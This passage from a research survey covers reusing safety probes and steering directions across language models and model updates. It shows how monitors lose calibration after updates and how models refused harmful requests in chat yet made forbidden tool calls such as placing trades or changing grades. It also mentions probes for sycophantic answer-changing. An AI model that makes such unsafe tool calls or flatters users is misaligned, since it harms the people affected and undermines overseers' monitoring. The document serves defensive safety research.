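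Aligner covers the widest range of models, including commercial ones, though all of them date from 2024 or earlier. SafeGene covers 20 fine-tuned models from five starting models, and HyperSafe covers 24 from two. The open models in these studies are small by current standards, mostly with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Both SafeGene and ALIGNBEAM were tested only on single requests, so their results are weak evidence of how well they would work in long conversations or on agents that run commands. A correction that acts on the first six tokens of an answer is least useful there, because an agent may take a harmful action many steps after a harmless beginning.

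## Do probes and steering directions survive a change of model?

HyperSafe and the disentangled adapters attach whole networks to a model's activations, but many safety tools use a single direction. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that computes a score $w \cdot h + b$ from an activation vector $h$ and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold $T$. Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations while the model runs to change its behavior. A developer can find such a direction by averaging a model's activations on harmful requests and subtracting the average on harmless ones.

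A direction is a list of thousands of numbers, one for each dimension of a layer in a particular network, so it seems harder to reuse than a cost model or a text corrector. That makes it a hard test of whether the parts of safety knowledge can be stored separately. If this works for directions, a developer can keep the learned distinction between harmful and harmless requests and replace only the part that depends on how a network encodes them.

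### Why a direction cannot simply be copied

Two networks need not store the same information in the same positions. Suppose model A represents a harmful request as (3, 1) and a harmless one as (1, 1). A probe that reads the first number can tell them apart. Model B contains the same information rotated by 90 degrees, so the requests become (−1, 3) and (−1, 1). The probe from A reads −1 for both and can't tell them apart, but a probe that reads the second number could.

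*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested ordinary probes copied between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and number of layers. The copied probes did no better than chance. Probes cannot be copied between models of different widths.

One solution is to fit a linear map between the models. The developer runs the same harmless sentences through both and subtracts each model's average activation. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the results for sentence $i$, the orthogonal Procrustes method finds the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings them closest together:

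$$R=\arg\min_{R^\top R=I}\sum_i \lVert R a_i-b_i\rVert^2 = UV^\top,\qquad \text{where}\quad \sum_i b_i a_i^\top=U\Sigma V^\top .$$

The probe for model B is then $w_B = R\,w_A$. In the example, $R$ turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), which is the probe that works.

The other solution avoids coordinates altogether. Bakker and Louizos choose $k$ example texts as anchors and describe every input by its angle to each of them:

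$$r(x)=\big[s(x,a_1),\dots,s(x,a_k)\big],\qquad s(x,a)=\arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a)\rVert},$$

where $a_1,\dots,a_k$ are now the anchor texts and $g$ joins the activations from all layers into one long vector. A rotation doesn't change angles. The two requests in the example are 27 degrees apart in both models. With 300 anchors, every model yields 300 numbers, whatever its size, and the same probe can read all of them. A new model only has to process the anchors once, and nobody has to label anything.

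### How well anchor-based probes transfer

Bakker and Louizos measured their probes by AUROC, as Bolla did with critics. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, given here as a percentage, so guessing scores 50. They trained a probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and transferred it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The transferred probe scored 94.8, compared with 96.0 for a probe trained on the large model.

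The large model's probe scored near chance on the small model, where even a probe trained on the small model scored only 68.2. The small model's probe worked far better on the large model than on its own, probably because the large model separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

Safety monitoring was harder. Each model answered prompts from two datasets, the classifier Llama Guard labelled the answers as safe or unsafe, and the probe had to predict the label from the model's activations. The first two rows of the table are averages over six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The other rows show models from families not used to develop the probes.

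| Probe | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same model | 94.9 | 87.5 |
| Transferred among the six models | 86.4 | 83.6 |
| Transferred to OLMo-3-7B | 79.2 | 87.6 |
| Transferred to Gemma-3-12B | 63.0 | 72.6 |
| Transferred to GPT-OSS-20B | 57.5 | 66.9 |

The low BeaverTails figures are uncertain because at most 4.8% of the newer models' answers were unsafe. A mathematics test gives clearer evidence that transfer failed. A probe trained on GPT-OSS scored about 78.5 at predicting whether the model would solve a problem, so the model's activations contained the relevant information, but a transferred probe scored 52.4 on the same task.

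### A closer fit can transfer worse

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) compared the two approaches on all 30 ordered pairs of six models from four families. They fitted the maps on 600 neutral sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset and used activations from one layer in each network, about 60% of the way through. The four main tasks used two sets of harmful and harmless requests, one set of true and false statements, and one set of hard and easy mathematics problems.

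With the same kind of probe, the rotation scored about 82 and the anchor method 71. The rotation did better with the simplest probe, the difference between the two classes' average activations. On the first 12 pairs, these probes scored 97.8 and 97.0 on the two sets of requests, within a point of similar probes trained on the target model. On true and false statements, they scored 82.4, compared with 87.3 for the probes trained on the target model.

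More flexible maps, which can stretch the activations as well as rotate them, matched the two models' activations more closely than pure rotations did, but probes transferred with them worked less well. In the table, fit is the average cosine similarity between mapped and actual activations on neutral sentences not used to fit the map.

| Map | Fit | AUROC after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation (Procrustes) | 0.60 | 87.8 |
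| Rotation after rescaling each direction | 0.68 | 85.1 |
| Ridge regression | 0.71 | 84.6 |
| Rotation plus a small neural network | 0.66 | 85.3 |

The reason is that neutral text hardly varies in some of the directions a probe needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations on neutral text have a variance of 100 along a "topic" direction and 0.01 along a "harm" direction. Ridge regression scales each direction by variance / (variance + penalty). With a penalty of 0.1, it keeps 99.9% of topic but only 9% of harm, so the map predicts neutral text well and almost erases the direction the probe needs. A rotation avoids this because it doesn't shrink any direction. Alpman and Altun found this pattern of shrinkage in real models, and fitting the maps on 20,000 sentences instead of 600 did not remove it.

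Optimizing a probe for the source model can also make it transfer less well. With one type of probe for true and false statements, more training data raised the score on the source model from 83 to 89 but lowered the score after transfer from 72 to 62. McKinney and colleagues found the same with reward functions, where longer training improved the source agent but hurt new ones.

The method was weaker on sycophancy, where the probe had to predict whether the target model would abandon its answer to agree with the user. The simple probes scored 71 after transfer, compared with 78 for those trained on the target. Part of the drop came from the models giving in on different prompts, which changed the correct labels. A sycophancy probe is like a critic in this respect, because its correct output depends on how a particular model behaves. A harmfulness probe is more like a cost function, since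 the harmfulness of a request is the same whichever model reads it.

A developer who still has the labelled examples gains little from transferring a probe. On XSTest, one of the sets of requests, the transferred probe was only as good as one trained on four or fewer labelled examples from the new model. On the mathematics problems, it was as good as one trained on 57. Alpman and Altun recommend transfer mainly when the original examples are gone or the developer cannot share them.

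### Probes after an update

Most new models a developer has to monitor are updated versions of the old one, so the simplest option is to keep using the same probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this with two models, four kinds of probe and 12 updates, for a total of 2,520 comparisons across different layers and repeated training runs.

After quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, only 1% to 3% of probes lost five or more points of AUROC. The share was 43% after fine-tuning with small adapters and 54% after fine-tuning a quantized model. About one probe in seven fell below an AUROC of 70 after fine-tuning. Across all updates, probes for private information had large losses most often, in 57% of comparisons, compared with only 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar.

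Fine-tuning had mostly moved the information without destroying it. In a sample of 42 cases, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new versions of the model, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the mapped activations. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or got back above 70.

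### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

AUROC measures only how a probe ranks inputs, but a deployed probe also needs a threshold. An update can leave the ranking unchanged and still make the threshold useless. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that scores for harmless and harmful prompts are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3, respectively, and each has a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless prompts. The table shows what happens if an update shifts every score by the same amount.

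| | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0% | 75.0% | 98.3 |
| All scores rise by 1.3 | 15.2% | 97.6% | 98.3 |
| All scores fall by 1.3 | 0.01% | 26.6% | 98.3 |

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found shifts of this size in real models. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. In 10 of 18 tests, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when they replaced a base version of Mistral-7B with the instruction-trained one. In one test the probe instead flagged too few prompts, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.58 points, so none of the 18 probes would have counted as damaged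 under Duan's criteria.

The developer can correct for this by rescoring the harmless prompts that set the original threshold with the updated model, then moving the threshold until it again flags 1% of them. In the invented example, the threshold rises to 3.63 after an upward shift, which restores the original false-alarm and detection rates. In nine of Shire and Kim's tests, this method brought the false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target on average. It does not guarantee the old detection rate. After the Mistral update, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before.

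Mapping the new model's activations back to the old model's did not reliably fix the probe's threshold. Shire and Kim tried this in 27 tests, nine of them on models they had fine-tuned themselves. The false-alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests when they used ridge regression, and in 13 when they used a rotation. A developer who repairs a probe this way should therefore also reset its threshold.

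The stored prompts must resemble those the probe will be used on. Alpman and Altun set the threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, but at that threshold the transferred probes flagged 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest, many of which are worded to sound dangerous. Probes trained on the target model flagged 27%, so transfer was not the main cause of these false positives. When the threshold was set on some of XSTest's safe prompts instead, the transferred probes flagged about 5% of the remaining safe prompts and caught 81% of the unsafe ones, while probes trained on the target model caught 86%.

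### Moving a steering direction

A steering direction needs the right length as well as the right orientation, because too weak a push does nothing and too strong a push garbles the output. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, average the difference between a language model's activations on safe and unsafe versions of the same prompt. They move this direction $v_s$ to the target with a map $M$ and rescale it:

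$$v_t=\beta\,\lVert v_s\rVert\,\frac{M v_s}{\lVert M v_s\rVert},\qquad h \leftarrow h+\alpha\, v_t,$$

where $\beta$ is the ratio of typical activation sizes in the two models and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Transfer between language models came first, and Poppi and colleagues cite several 2025 papers on it. For example, Youcheng Huang and others learned linear maps between models and found that steering directions still worked after being transferred. Femi Bello and others studied this kind of transfer within model families, and Alan Chen and others transferred both probes and steering directions.

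Poppi and colleagues extended this to image generators. They found the direction from 1,000 prompt pairs and fitted the map on 27,000 harmless texts, so they needed no unsafe data from the generator. A direction from Llama 3.1, mapped by a rotation, cut the share of unsafe images from the generator Flux1-Schnell from 30.7% to 3.8%. A direction learned on the generator itself cut it to 8.5%, and a random direction only to 28.1%.

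The steering acts on the part of the generator that processes the prompt, which is itself a language network, so this is a smaller change of model than it seems. Results varied between generators. On Z-Image-Turbo, unsafe images fell from 30.4% to 0.2%, but a standard measure of how far the images depart from a reference set rose from 31.7 to 73.5. Steering in a random direction also lowered unsafe images, to 17.1%. Some of the apparent safety gain may therefore come from disturbing the generator rather than from knowledge about harm.

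In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) transferred steering directions between models that call tools (issue commands to other software). They estimated each direction from a small model's activations just before it responded, giving more weight to requests that often led to unsafe calls. They then used harmless inputs to fit a map from the small model to a larger one, and subtracted the mapped direction from the larger model's activations. The rate of unsafe calls fell by 35 percentage points when they transferred the direction from Llama-3.1-8B to the 70B version, and by 8 points from Ministral 8B to 14B. Random directions changed the rate by less than 2 points, and accuracy on ordinary tool tasks fell by less than 3 points.

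The size of the reduction is uncertain, ranging from 12 to 39 points for the 70B model depending on which language model judged the calls. The method also found no setting for reducing unsafe calls in the Qwen models, which had made no relevant calls in the test used to choose the steering strength. Directions learned on the large model itself were sometimes better, and choosing the strength required testing that model anyway.

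### From refusing in text to acting with tools

A safety behavior can fail to carry over from chat to tool use even when the model stays the same. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares matched versions of requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version is an ordinary chat message, and another gives the model tools for actions such as placing a trade, retrieving a patient record or changing a grade. The paper measures how often a model makes a forbidden tool call after refusing the matching harmful request in chat.

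| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to an unsafe call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R's figure is low only because it called a tool on just 11% of harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe. A system prompt with explicit safety rules lowered the rate for every model, but Qwen's was still 39%. The versions with tools also named the tools in the request, so the change in wording may explain part of the gap.

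Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause in each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless chat requests. Activations along this direction were weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. In all five, weaker activations predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC of 76 to 86. But restoring the activations to their level in chat prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models. It prevented 90% in Gemma, almost always by stopping the model from calling a tool. When the models still called a tool, at least 80% of the calls were unsafe. The direction mostly controls whether a model calls a tool, and has little effect on whether the call is safe.

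Stronger steering has the same problem. In Mistral and Llama, the strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of legitimate ones. Weaker steering on Mistral lowered unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing legitimate use. Bonás and colleagues found a similar pattern. They accepted only strengths that preserved ordinary tool use and got a partial reduction. Their direction may also have worked better because it came from tool calls, while Gupta and colleagues' came from chat. Both groups tested Llama-3.1-70B, so running the two directions on the same requests would show how much the source matters.
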